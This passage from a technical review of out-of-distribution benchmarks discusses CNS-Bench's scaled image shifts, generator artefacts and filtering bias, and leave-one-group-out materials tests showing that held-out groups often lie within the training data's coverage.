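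| Scale | ConvNeXt-B | ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 91% | 87% |
| 1 | 92% | 89% | 88% |
| 1.5 | 89% | 85% | 87% |
| 2 | 85% | 80% | 86% |
| 2.5 | 79% | 72% | 81% |

CLIP ranks last at scale 0 and first at scale 2. A benchmark with a single strength of shift would have shown only one of these rankings. The pattern varied between individual shifts. When CNS-Bench compared accuracy losses across network designs, the ranking changed considerably for paintings and stayed the same for cartoons.

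CNS-Bench uses a separately trained adapter for each shift, so a scale of 1.5 for snow need not be as large a change as 1.5 for pencil sketch. The scale can therefore order sketches by strength, but it can't show whether sketches are further from photographs than snow scenes are.

### Errors that come from the generator

A generator can introduce faults besides the intended shift. Friedman and Chowers usually left out the strongest setting of their third shift for ImageNet pictures because it produced obvious artefacts. In CNS-Bench, a strong adapter can change the object so much that it no longer belongs to its class, and a classifier that correctly rejects the original label would be marked wrong.

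CNS-Bench therefore filtered the images automatically. On a hand-labelled set, the filter removed 88% of the images that no longer showed the class, along with 12% of the good ones. An earlier kind of filter, based only on how well CLIP matched the image to its description, removed 36% of the good ones. People checked images left in the benchmark and found that about 1% did not show their class.

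The new filter still relies on CLIP and DINOv2, and the benchmark tests versions of both. Pictures that CLIP recognises poorly are more likely to be missing from the test, which could explain part of CLIP's lead at high scales. A filter based on people's judgements, or on models that the benchmark doesn't test, would avoid this problem.

Comparing each picture with its own version at scale 0 cancels out artefacts that are present throughout the series, but not those that grow with the scale. The researchers acknowledge that they can't always attribute a failure to the intended change. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on a mixture of the images and ImageNet photographs raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R from 27% to 38%, which is some evidence that the images resemble real renditions. Drawings made by people at several levels of detail would help check whether the failure points are realistic.

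### Held-out groups that were already covered

The largest check on whether hand-picked shifts are really outside the training data comes from chemistry. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) built over 700 tests. For each test, they removed one group of materials from a database, such as every material that contains iron or every crystal with a certain symmetry, then trained on the rest and tested on the missing group. The main task was to predict formation energy, the energy gained or lost when a material forms from its elements.

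Models did well on most of these tests, even though a model tested on iron compounds, for example, had never trained on one. When the researchers left out one element at a time, a neural network called ALIGNN scored an R² above 0.95 (1 is a perfect prediction) in 85% of the tests. XGBoost, a much simpler method based on decision trees, did so in 68%. When the researchers left out one crystal symmetry at a time, ALIGNN scored above 0.95 every time.

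Li and colleagues then compared where the training and test materials lay in a space of chemical and structural features. In most tests, the supposedly new materials lay in regions that the training data covered well. A slightly stretched cubic crystal, for example, is classed under a different symmetry but has almost the same structure, so removing all cubic crystals from the training data still leaves many similar ones. The tests with poor results mostly contained materials outside the covered regions.

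The hardest elements included hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. On these tests, more training data or longer training brought little improvement and sometimes made the results worse. Averaging over all the tests would therefore overstate both how well the models extrapolate and how much larger training sets help. However, a model with a low R² could still have learned something useful. ALIGNN's predictions for oxygen compounds were consistently too high but had a correlation of 0.9 with the true values, so a simple correction could remove much of the error.

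Coverage also depended on how the models described the elements. Most received properties such as electronegativity, which place a missing element among its neighbours in the periodic table, so removing iron leaves only a small gap between manganese and cobalt. A language model that received each element as a separate word had nothing in its input to link iron to those neighbours, and it did worst in most of the tests with a missing element.

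Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, apply a similar idea to tabular data. If the correct answer rises and falls like a wave, a model can use the data on either side to fill a gap much narrower than one wavelength. A gap as wide as the wavelength is a real test of extrapolation. The size of a shift therefore depends on both how far the test data are from the training data and how quickly the correct answer changes.

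### What carries over to images and games

The lesson about coverage also applies to image models trained on web data. "Sketch" is a human category, much like "contains iron", and most of a sketch test falls within the region that these models' training data cover.

The finding about larger training sets doesn't carry over as clearly, because the CLIP models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained only on natural images seem to have improved on renditions when trained on more photographs. Image researchers also have no agreed list of features that matter, comparable to the periodic table, so they have less reason to trust any one map of what the training data cover.

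New Procgen game levels are like most of the materials tests, because they come from the same generator as the training levels. The shift from altered rules is harder to measure. The frozen Pong opponent can produce screens whose parts all occurred in training, so checking the height of each paddle separately would reveal nothing new. If only the reward changes, the distance between screens could be 0. A measure for games would also have to compare what follows each action and how many points it earns.
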